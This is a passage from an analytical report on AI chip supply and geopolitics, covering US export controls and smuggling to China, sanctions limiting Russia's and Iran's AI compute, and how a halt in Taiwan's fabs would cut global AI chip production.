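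A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight also list a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

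The data-centre provision exempts compute that runs only commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models.

The official text says that the rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates publication to 19 November. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Other accounts differ on the timing. The press release from BIS (2026) is dated 15 November, while Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says that the government announced the rule on Monday, 16 November. TechSpot wrote two days later that it "took effect immediately".

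The rule could fail in court. WilmerHale note that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented compute. BIS now says the October 2023 controls already covered some of this trade, including chips in data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute. Many operators had understood the law differently.

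Enforcement may also be half-hearted. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, takes this as a sign that the Commerce Department resisted it. In the same month, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delayed until January 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. But according to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would make large diversions harder to hide.

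### What China would keep in a crisis

A provider can cut off rented compute in a day by closing the customer's account. If China had 3 million H100e at home and 1 million abroad, a complete cut-off would remove a quarter of the compute its companies could use. They could also lose any models and data stored only on the foreign servers.

Smuggled chips stay in China and keep working until they wear out, though their owners cannot count on Nvidia for repairs. The government may have to find these chips before it can use them, because its published total for AI compute appears to leave them out. New deliveries would probably fall sharply if a war or blockade disrupted trade with Southeast Asia. The loss would be serious, since Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, about as much compute as Huawei could make in a year under a full embargo at 2026 production rates.

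### Have the controls widened the gap?

The chips China has received since 2022 were on average about half as powerful as those that went elsewhere. If they had been equally powerful, China would have had about 6 million H100e in mid-2026 instead of 3 million. This is only a rough guide to how much compute China would have had without the controls.

The real loss may be larger, since Chinese companies would probably have bought more chips as well. Foundry and memory capacity was also scarce, so chips that Nvidia could not sell to China mostly went to other customers, many of them American. But China's government might have pushed companies towards weaker Chinese chips even without American controls.

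Supporters of the controls can also cite the rise in the American share of new compute since 2022, though the controls explain only part of it because American companies also greatly increased their spending. Chinese companies' willingness to smuggle and rent chips is better evidence that they lack good substitutes. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the controls limit these companies' access to compute but do not keep the best chips from them.

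The 2025 ban on H20 sales shows how much compute can still reach China through smuggling. Legal H20 sales had averaged roughly 44,000 H100e a quarter, and the smuggling that the Financial Times reported during the ban supplied about the same amount of processing power. But it supplied far less memory, because it involved only about 24,000 chips, compared with nearly 300,000 H20s in an average quarter. The ban therefore probably did more to limit how many users Chinese companies could serve than how large a model they could train.

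American developers have more compute, but their models are not far ahead of Chinese ones. Observers saw Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap between freely downloadable models and the leading American ones.

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, argued that American companies should be allowed to compete in China because their sales would help hold back Chinese rivals. Chinese chip designers seem to be taking over their home market. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh, but other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

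Extra demand for Chinese chips cannot raise production much while high-bandwidth memory is scarce. China restricted H20 imports after the United States allowed them again, so Beijing was evidently willing to give up foreign chips to help its own industry. The controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese chips, mainly by giving Chinese designers guaranteed customers and programmers a reason to write software for those chips. Over several years, that could fund more factories.

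So far, China has lost much more compute to the export controls than it has gained from them. Its 3 million H100e include the chips it made for itself, so even if the controls had caused all of that production, China would still be about 3 million short of the rough comparison above. With free access to Nvidia's chips, China might have entered a crisis with twice as much installed compute but a weaker chip industry. That would have left it better off in a short war, but worse off in one that lasted long enough for the imported chips to wear out.

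## What have sanctions done to the computing supply of Russia and Iran?

Sanctions have cut Russia's supply of AI chips far more deeply than export controls have cut China's. Russia produces about 2% of the world's GDP but probably has only 10,000 to 50,000 H100e, less than 0.2% of the world's AI compute. It has still kept making missiles throughout its war in Ukraine. The figures for Russia and Iran rest on weak evidence, especially Iran's.

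### What the foundries stopped making

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion began, TSMC told its Russian customers it would suspend sales to them, according to TechCentral.ie's *AMD, Intel and TSMC reportedly block chip sales to Russia* (2022). The best-known Russian designs it made were the Baikal and Elbrus processors. Baikal Electronics had ordered more than 200,000 processors and received about 60,000. Its chief executive complained in 2025 that more than 150,000 finished or partly finished processors were still in Taiwan and nobody had refunded the money (www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025)).

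These were ordinary processors for computers and servers, so losing them barely affected Russia's AI compute, which depended on Nvidia. But Russia's attempts to replace TSMC show how little of the supply chain it has. According to TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate*, about half of Baikal's chips were defective when it tried to have them packaged in Russia.

Russia's best production line, at Mikron near Moscow, works at roughly 90 nanometres. According to Tom's Hardware, the country aims to reach 65 nanometres by 2030. The leading chipmakers reached that node in about 2006. A 90-nanometre Pentium 4 from 2004 had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the 80 billion transistors in one H100 would cover more than 700 square centimetres, about the area of a 300 mm wafer.

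Russia also has no memory production comparable to Samsung's or SK Hynix's, and its government has made the shortage worse. Since 2022 Russia has allowed "parallel imports", meaning branded goods brought in without the brand owner's consent. In May 2026 the industry ministry removed Samsung, SK Hynix and dozens of other brands from the list of permitted brands, apparently to help Russian manufacturers. Importers who continue to bring in these brands without consent risk having their goods seized at customs. By the autumn data centres were short of memory and officials were discussing how to reverse the removal, according to CNews' *Закрученные гайки привели к дефициту «железа» и памяти в России* (2026).

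### How many AI chips does Russia have?

The Russian IT company T1 estimated in March 2026 that commercial data centres in Russia used the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and that companies had the equivalent of about 8,000 more on their own premises. At 0.315 H100e per A100, the total is about 5,700 H100e. T1 based its estimate on official statistics on digital technology spending by 260,000 companies, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026).

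T1's total is almost certainly too low, because a single smuggling route brought in more than that within five months. In *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used commercial trade data to trace 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers from an Indian pharmaceutical company to Russia between April and August 2024. They confirmed that 998 contained H100s. With eight chips in each, that is about 8,000 H100e. The exports were legal in India, and the buyers were two Russian trading companies, as TechSpot notes. Some of the servers may have left Russia again, but T1 probably misses them because their owners don't advertise sanctioned equipment.

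Spending estimates suggest an even larger number. A director of the server maker Yadro estimated that Russia bought about 60 billion roubles' worth of AI servers in 2025, while a competitor, Fplus, estimated 30 to 40 billion (CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026)). The Indian shipments averaged $260,000 a server, or $32,500 per H100. At that price and about 76 roubles to the dollar, 30 to 60 billion roubles would buy 12,000 to 24,000 H100e. If importers charged twice as much, the same money would buy 6,000 to 12,000.

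| Evidence | What it covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| T1's estimate | Chips in use, early 2026 | about 5,700 |
| Indian shipments | One route, April to August 2024 | about 8,000 |
| Spending on AI servers | Purchases in 2025 | 12,000 to 24,000 |

The low end of the range, 10,000 H100e, covers the Indian shipments plus some older systems, and the high end, 50,000, represents two years of purchases at the highest rate. Even 50,000 would be well below the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre.

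Individual Russian clusters are small. Moscow State University's MSU-270 supercomputer cost at least $37.4 million, enough to buy about 1,150 H100s at the Indian price. The university reportedly got its Nvidia parts through a Chinese intermediary, under the invented brand name "Solar Peak". UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, relayed this from an investigation by the exiled Russian publication T-invariant. A cluster that HSE University in Moscow plans to open by the end of 2026 is rated at 360 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic. If its chips are half as fast at 8 bits, as Nvidia's B200 is, the cluster will amount to about 90 H100e. An earlier Russian plan called for up to ten supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*.

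New supply also seems to be dwindling. Mikhail Khulapov of the Russian technology firm Kodik estimates that parallel imports of servers with GPUs fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six (Inc. Russia). His estimate is one vendor's impression, not a count. If he is right, Russia will import perhaps a thousand H100e in 2026, compared with the about 23 million that Nvidia ships that year.

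Sanctions are only one reason for Russia's position. Countries other than the United States and China produce about 57% of the world's GDP and have 5 to 6 million H100e, so Russia would have roughly 200,000 if its share were proportional to its economy. But many of its specialists have emigrated, and the social media company VK lost more than 80% of its share value in five years despite state support, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. Even in peacetime, Russia would probably have had less than its proportional share.

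The Russian government can at least direct much of the AI compute the country has. Fplus estimates that the state sector made 50% to 60% of AI server purchases in 2025, and the state also controls Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a leading AI developer.

### What the customs records show

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers rely on the records of the countries that sell to it. Risinger and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) uses these records to track 50 types of goods that the sanctioning countries consider critical to the war, including chips, navigation equipment and machine tools. They work at the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, which campaigns for tighter sanctions. They found that the total value of these imports had fallen by more than half and stayed down for a long time, although Russia's arms factories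 needed more of the goods than before. China's share of the imports rose from 25–30% before the invasion to 75–85%.

The data cover 97% to 98% of Russia's total imports but leave out the United Arab Emirates and only partly cover Hong Kong. Both are suspected transit points for controlled electronics, so chip imports may have fallen less than the data suggest.

KSE Institute (2024) had earlier found a much smaller effect from sanctions, with Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the level before sanctions. Different product lists and trade records may explain part of the contrast. Enforcement also tightened in December 2023, when the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry.

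The studies disagree somewhat about the routes goods take into Russia. Ito (2026) compared what possible transit countries bought from the EU with what they sold to Russia, product by product, from 2019 to 2024 (*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*). Direct EU exports fell sharply, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea increased their sales of comparable goods to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs-union partners, apart from network equipment sent to Kazakhstan. Hong Kong took over much of the processor trade that the sanctioning countries had given up, which suggests that many of the chips are still Western products.

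In 2025 China charged Russia about 300% more for some of these goods than it charged other customers. Risinger and Hilgenstock compare what Russia pays all its suppliers with the world price and find a much smaller premium, under 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be right, because they use different benchmarks and Russia buys some expensive goods from other suppliers at a discount. Neither figure is precise, since goods under one customs code can differ greatly in quality. Russia was also already paying China a premium in 2021.

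The Bank of Finland reports that Chinese and Turkish export prices rose much more for Russia than for other markets. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that Russia's import prices rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. Its new suppliers were generally in cheaper countries, so the increase probably came from sellers charging Russia more. They also found that countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply of two thirds of strategic products.

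### Why Russia can make missiles but not large AI clusters

Investigators who take apart Russian weapons keep finding Western chips. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Most such components are ordinary commercial parts, many of them designed years earlier. They process sensor signals, calculate position or move control surfaces. Newer chips would often do these jobs no better.

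The quantities of chips needed for missiles are also small. A factory that makes 2,000 missiles a year, each with 100 imported chips at $20 apiece, would spend $4 million a year on chips. Even at four times the price, the total would be $16 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the missiles. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost $325 million at the Indian price and $1.3 billion at four times that.

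Olson's argument about wartime shortages applies well to the missile chips. Cars, appliances and industrial machines use similar parts, so a government can divert them from less important uses, and thousands of distributors around the world sell them. A few crates can hold a year's supply. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group on the KSE Institute's list that Russia has imported more of than before the invasion. Its arms factories need these tools, and it paid a Chinese markup of nearly 300% to get them.

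AI chips have few sellers and far fewer substitutes. A buyer needs thousands of current chips that work together, plus matching network equipment, and must keep buying to keep up with rivals. Without the manufacturer's support, a breakdown can mean replacing a whole machine, so owners must buy spares or accept losing part of a cluster, according to Коммерсантъ's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*. Switching to another maker's chips practically means rewriting the code, according to T1.

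Customs records can't show how much this has held Russia back, because they put AI processors in the same category as cheap controllers. The total value of imports in that category could fall sharply while imports of AI chips rose slightly, or the reverse.

### Chinese chips and rented computing power

In May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. But China's big internet companies were already competing for Huawei's output (Reuters, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model*, 2026). A source told Bryanski that the talks were inconclusive (*Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*). Another state bank, VTB, put a cluster of Chinese GPUs into trial operation, but its deputy head said importing them on an industrial scale was difficult (24 Канал, *Навіть чіпи замінили на китайські*). China's own chip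 shortage therefore limits Russia's supply too, whatever the two governments agree.

Russia's other option is to rent computing power abroad. Russian companies spent $909 million on foreign computer services in the second quarter of 2026, 30% more than in the first, although that includes software and licences. A recent decree lets companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate. Its Freedom Holding plans a cluster of up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server and 2.5 H100e per chip, the full cluster would provide about 6,000 H100e, more than T1 counted in all of Russia. But Freedom's founder has cut his business ties with Russia, and the American rule of November 2026 also covers large-scale rentals to Russian companies.

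Gref says that Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones and blames a lack of computing power. He has an interest in that explanation, and a gap in months is hard to measure. Russian customers are turning to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Anyone can download many of these models, so Russia can use capable AI without the compute to train it. It still needs chips to run the models for large numbers of users.

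### Iran

Iran has been under American trade restrictions for decades. Ukrainian investigators who took apart an Iranian-made Shahed-136 drone in 2022 still concluded that American companies had made 40 of the 52 components they examined, according to a CNN report of January 2023. But Iran has no fab that could make AI chips.

There seems to be no public count of Iran's AI chips, not even a rough one like T1's for Russia. The best-known Iranian supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a rating of 0.56 petaflops. That is about the rating of eight H100s, or of one of the Dell servers that reached Russia from India, for 64-bit scientific calculations. Iran may have acquired far more computing power since then, by smuggling or by renting abroad, so Simorgh is a poor guide to its present capacity.

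### What carries over to China

Russia's experience suggests that cutting off AI chips would not stop China from making weapons. China would be in a stronger position than Russia was, because it makes large numbers of older chips and supplies most of Russia's.

An embargo on China, like the sanctions on Russia, would probably do most damage to imports in its first months, before new routes opened. Russian server imports fell from about $210 million in February 2022 to $43 million in June, with a brief peak in April as companies stocked up, according to one distributor cited in CNews' *Поставки серверов в Россию упали в 5 раз* (2022). Two years later, hundreds of advanced servers were reaching Russia through India.

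China, unlike Russia, does not depend almost entirely on imported AI chips. Even under a full embargo, Huawei could match the highest estimate of Russia's total stock with five or six weeks of production at 2026 rates. China also starts with about 3 million H100e and has many more engineers than Russia who can maintain those chips and write software for other ones.

China would be worse off than Russia in one respect, because it would have no comparable supplier to turn to if the sanctioning countries cut it off. Russia could turn to China, which has a larger economy and its own chip industry, even if it paid four times the normal price. Smugglers could bring some chips into China, but the 50,000 H100e that would transform Russia's position would add less than 2% to China's compute.

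## How much AI chip production would be left if Taiwan's stopped?

If Taiwan's chip plants stopped, AI chip production outside China would probably fall by about 95% in the first year. This estimate is rough because there is little public data on how many chips packaging plants elsewhere could finish. TSMC's Arizona fab could make processor dies for several times as many chips as those plants could package. Installed chips would keep working, so states would keep most of their existing compute but lose nearly all the growth they expected.

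### Processor dies

Published figures for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data) range from 62% to 92%. The American think tank ITIF puts it at 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* takes the same figure from a 2021 industry report and applies it to process nodes below 10 nanometres. Bloomberg Economics puts the share at 62%, using capacity data from 2024.

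The lower figure is a poor guide to AI chip production, probably because it counts Intel and Samsung fabs that mostly make processors for laptops and phones. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) says Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, some of which are needed for AI.

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the main alternative to its fabs in Taiwan. It can make about 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nanometres, according to the consultant Handel Jones, quoted by United Daily News from a December 2026 New York Times story. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan make 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month. Nvidia's Blackwell is a 4-nanometre chip, so Arizona can make its dies. Its successor, Rubin, needs a 3-nanometre process that TSMC so far runs only in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment for a second Arizona fab was due to start arriving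 in the fourth quarter of 2026, and for a third in September 2027.

Arizona's 30,000 wafers a month could supply about 5.2 million Blackwell chips a year, or 13 million H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. About 64 Blackwell dies of 8 square centimetres fit on a wafer. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 45% of them would work, enough for about 14 chips at two dies each.

But most of those wafers now go to other products. Mint's *'No more wafers'* reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the fab would make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If each measures about 1 square centimetre, Apple alone uses roughly half of the fab's capacity. To get the full 13 million H100e, the American government would have to take wafers from Apple, AMD and others.

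TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make them, according to Mint. Samsung's most advanced fabs are in South Korea, and it is investing about $45 billion in two more in Texas, Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Intel is expanding in Arizona and has announced a campus in Ohio.

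Neither company could start making Nvidia's chips immediately, because each foundry has its own design rules. Engineers would have to redo much of the chip's layout and test it again, which would probably take a year or more. Japan could currently contribute even less. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto makes older kinds of chip, and the state-backed start-up Rapidus does not plan to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips until 2027.

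### Packaging

Dies made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's fab there produced its first dies for Nvidia's GB300 in July 2026, and they were flown to Taiwan to be finished, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). In December TSMC was still doing all of its advanced packaging in Asia.

TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona. Chen (2026) reports in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand capacity there.

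Another American firm, GlobalFoundries, will make interposers for TSMC in New York State, but volume production will not begin until the first half of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that the agreement does not cover the remaining steps of bonding the dies and memory to each interposer, attaching the assembly to a base and testing it. Interposers are also specific to each chip design. The deal is for CoWoS-S, which uses one continuous piece of silicon, whereas Blackwell uses CoWoS-L.

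Some advanced packaging capacity exists outside Taiwan. Intel packages its own large processors in the United States and Malaysia, and Samsung and Amkor have suitable lines in South Korea. Intel's method joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the base, so a chip designed for CoWoS would need changes before Intel could package it. These plants could therefore finish few of Nvidia's current chips in the first months.

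### Memory and servers

Memory production would fall much less. SK Hynix and Samsung together hold about 83% of the HBM market, and their main HBM plants are in South Korea. Micron, an American company, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so some of its output would be lost.

SK Hynix depends on Taiwan for HBM4, its newest generation of memory, because it agreed in 2024 that TSMC would make the die at the bottom of each stack. Nvidia's Rubin chips use HBM4, but its Blackwell chips use an older type. This dependence would therefore matter little while the only dies available were the 4-nanometre ones made in Arizona, which are used in Blackwell.

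Taiwanese companies also assemble most AI servers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. But large assemblers such as Foxconn and Wistron have plants in Mexico and Texas. Assembly is also easier to move than packaging, although a missing connector or cooling part from Taiwan could still delay a rack.

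### The surviving flow

Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100e in 2026. If it has kept the two-thirds share it had at the end of 2025, the world total is about 35 million, nearly all of it from designers outside China. The table gives estimates of how many AI chips each production step, taken alone, could support if Taiwan's production stopped and everyone else kept trading.

| Step | What remains | Assumption | Chips this allows (H100e a year) |
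|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | TSMC's Arizona fab | All 30,000 wafers a month go to Blackwell | 13 million |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung | 83% of present supply | 29 million |
| Advanced packaging | Plants in the United States, South Korea and Malaysia | 5% of present volume | 1.8 million |
| Server assembly | Plants in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | Half of present volume | 18 million |

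Production would fall to about 1.8 million H100e a year, limited by packaging. This assumes that 5% of packaging capacity would remain usable, which is a guess. At 10%, production would double to about 3.5 million, and if no remaining plant could adapt to the existing designs, it would be zero. The other assumptions matter much less. Even if only a quarter of Arizona's wafers went to AI chips, they would provide dies for more than 3 million H100e, which is more than the 1.8 million that could be packaged.

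If a war spread beyond Taiwan, a shortage of memory might also limit AI chip production. Bloomberg Economics assumes in its war scenario that fighting would damage port capacity in South Korea and Japan as well as China. HBM is light and valuable enough to send by air, but South Korean fabs need imported materials and fuel.

Deliveries would take time to fall to this level, because finished chips would still be on their way to server plants and data centres, and some would be waiting for electricity. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips to run down within weeks, so new installations would probably slow sharply within a few months.

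### Blockade, destruction and capture

A blockade would leave the fabs intact but keep finished chips in and materials out. Bloomberg Economics models a year-long blockade, though it thinks somebody would break it or China would lift it much sooner. After a blockade ended, restarting exports could take months if the fabs had sat idle for lack of materials or power.

If a blockade lasted six months and the restart took three more, the world outside China would lose about 25 million H100e of production at 2026 rates. That is more than three quarters of the world's stock of AI compute in mid-2026. TSMC could not make up the loss quickly because its advanced fabs already run close to full capacity.

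If fabs were destroyed, their production would be lost for much longer. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, and Bloomberg Economics says damage to fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims precisely. Cyberattacks could also cut off the fabs' electricity and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire.

If Taiwan's fabs were lost, production would depend on how fast packaging expanded elsewhere. It could rise to about 13 million H100e a year, the most Arizona's first fab could support, until other fabs opened. Those later fabs would also have to do without TSMC's research centres in Taiwan. TSMC prefers to introduce new processes near those centres, and Taiwanese rules require its overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind.

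If China captured Taiwan's fabs, the United States would be in much the same position as if they had been destroyed, unless China chose to sell it chips. That choice would give Beijing strong leverage. Participants in a tabletop exercise described in RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* generally found no good options after China took control of Taiwan, whether peacefully or by force. RAND blames a lack of earlier investment in fabs elsewhere.

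China might gain little AI compute from capturing Taiwan's fabs. The fabs need spare parts, software and materials from companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which would probably stop supplying them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely.

Even if every fab kept running, China would be short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All the Chinese HBM available to Huawei in 2026 would be enough for only about 320,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) if it went into chips like Nvidia's, instead of 120,000. A captured TSMC would be worth much more to China if South Korea kept supplying HBM.

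### What happens to the installed chips

A stock of 100 units that received no new chips would shrink to about 90 after two years if 5% failed each year, or to 81 if 10% did. If the stock had instead kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would have reached 900 over the same two years.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips, 10% fail each year | 100 | 90 | 81 |
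| No new chips, 5% fail each year | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Stock triples each year | 100 | 300 | 900 |

So 800 of the missing units come from lost growth, and only 10 to 19 from chips that failed. Growth might have slowed anyway, because electricity could have run short. But even if the stock had only doubled each year, it would have reached 400 units, and the loss from forgone growth would still be far larger than the loss from failed chips.

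Annual failure rates of 5% to 10% are plausible. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty HBM over 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year (220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54). The rate of permanent failure was probably lower, because engineers can return some chips to service after a restart or repair. But these chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

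Losses could be faster if, as Epoch AI estimates, a chip lasts three to six years. If the computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old provide 60% of the stock's computing power, and those over four years old less than 3%. If every chip lasted exactly three years, 60% of the stock would still work after two years without deliveries, but none would after three. If every chip lasted six years, 97% would still work after two years and 94% after three. A third year without new chips could therefore be much worse than the first two.

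Owners could slow the decline by taking parts from broken servers and running chips at lower power. They would also keep old chips that they would otherwise have replaced with more energy-efficient ones.

### What the economic models estimate

Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission studied the American market for logic chips in a November 2023 working paper. According to ITIF's summary, Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips that the United States imports, and a major disruption would raise the price that American producers pay by 59%. American fabs could increase their output by at most 5%, because they have little spare capacity. The 59% figure is for all logic chips, so the increase for AI chips would probably be larger, because they have far fewer alternative suppliers.

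Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year, including $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips. It assumed that an industry's revenue at risk is proportional to the share of its chips that comes from TSMC. It describes the total as a minimum and does not treat it as a loss of GDP. The estimate predates most of the growth in AI.

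Bloomberg Economics (February 2026) estimates the effect on GDP by combining the shocks from lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. For chips, it first cuts the output of the sectors that use them directly, in line with the shortage. It then traces the effects on those sectors' suppliers through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Where an industry suffers from both a chip shortage and lost exports, the model counts only the larger effect.

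| GDP loss in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

China's loss is 1.7 times America's in the war scenario. An October 2026 Epoch AI report by Daniel Carey finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey also uses input-output tables, but his ratio covers only chip shortages. China has a large lead in making electronics and cars, so a chip shortage affects more of its economy.

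The war scenario adds other losses that hit both countries, such as the end of trade between them and a fall in share prices. It also assumes that China keeps its own chips for its factories instead of exporting them, so chip-using production falls by 30% in China but by 65% to 75% elsewhere. Both assumptions bring the two countries' losses closer together. In the blockade scenario, where the chip shortage causes most of the damage, China's loss is 2.8 times America's, almost the same as Epoch AI's ratio.

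All these results depend on how easily companies can do without chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that they cannot, so a 60% shortage cuts output of advanced electronics by 60%. Under the production function used earlier for a sector short of chips, the same shortage cuts output by 23% if chips are 5% of costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2.

Forecasts of this kind overestimated the harm to Germany from losing Russian gas in 2022, but advanced chips would be much harder to replace than gas. The loss for electronics would probably be between the two figures, though much nearer to Bloomberg's for phones that contain only TSMC processors.

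Jacobs reports that a 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast an 11% fall in US output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving, a larger fall than Bloomberg estimates. The industry was seeking subsidies for American fabs at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But Bloomberg's figure for the United States could be too low, because it leaves out shortages of Chinese minerals and may understate a crash in AI investment.

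Giving more weight to high-end design can also change how an index ranks countries. Oxford Economics' *Measuring cross-country exposure to China-Taiwan tensions* (2024) ranks technologically advanced economies and Taiwan's neighbours as the most exposed, partly because much high-end design takes place in the United States and Europe.

### Who would lose more AI capacity?

The GDP models suggest that China would suffer more, but GDP losses are a poor guide to losses of AI compute. If a car factory in China closes, for example, the country loses a lot of output but no AI chips.

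The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. American chip designers depend on TSMC, which OpenAI chose to make its first AI chip, Jalapeño. Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips, and the Chinese foundry SMIC would keep running if Taiwan's fabs closed.

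American AI companies acknowledge this dependence. In its registration statement of 26 October 2026 for a planned share sale, Anthropic warned that a blockade or conflict could severely disrupt its supply of chips, ANI reports. The company added that efforts to build enough capacity outside Taiwan "remain in early stages" and might not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future. Anthropic describes the supply chain accurately, but companies list every serious risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that it expects a conflict.

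The opposing view starts from the fact that the United States had about seven times as much AI compute as China in mid-2026, and a halt in Taiwan would not remove any of it. The table compares the two countries two years later. If Taiwan operates normally, the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, with 78% of the new compute going to the United States and 5% to China. If Taiwan stops, 7.5% of chips fail each year and the United States gets all of the 1.8 million H100e a year that factories outside Taiwan can still make.

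| | United States (H100e) | China (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 22 million | 3 million | 7 to 1 |
| Two years later, Taiwan operating normally | 151 million | 11.3 million | 13 to 1 |
| Two years later, Taiwan stopped, China producing at its 2026 rate | 22 million | 4.7 million | 5 to 1 |
| Two years later, Taiwan stopped, China under full embargo | 22 million | 3.5 million | 6 to 1 |

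The United States ends up with 85% less compute than it would have had, and China with 58% to 69% less. China narrows the gap despite its small chip production because US compute stops growing. But China is still far behind after two years and would need many more years at these rates to catch up.

China's gain could be larger if its HBM production expanded as planned, or smaller if Japan joined an embargo.

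The American advantage in installed chips would matter most in a short war, but China's working supply chain would matter more in a war lasting several years, particularly if the United States had lost access to Taiwan's chip packaging and had no replacement ready.

Many people have seen Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield" that deters China from attacking, because an attack would cut off China's supply too. Lawfare suggests that export controls may be weakening this shield by denying China the most advanced chips. That is probably right for AI chips, but China's factories still use large numbers of other Taiwanese chips, and a loss of 8.9% of China's GDP in a blockade would give Beijing a strong reason to keep the fabs running.

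## Which materials and fuels could be withheld from chipmakers outside China?

China could disrupt chip production abroad without moving against Taiwan, by withholding materials that fabs and their suppliers use in small amounts. Gallium has been the hardest of these for buyers to replace, but AI processors are made of silicon and hardly depend on it. Chipmakers kept producing after the loss of helium and natural gas from the Persian Gulf in 2026, although that loss looked more dangerous. Taiwan's natural gas is still the most vulnerable supply, because the island stores only about 11 days' worth and a blockade could stop every tanker.

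### How a cheap input can stop a fab

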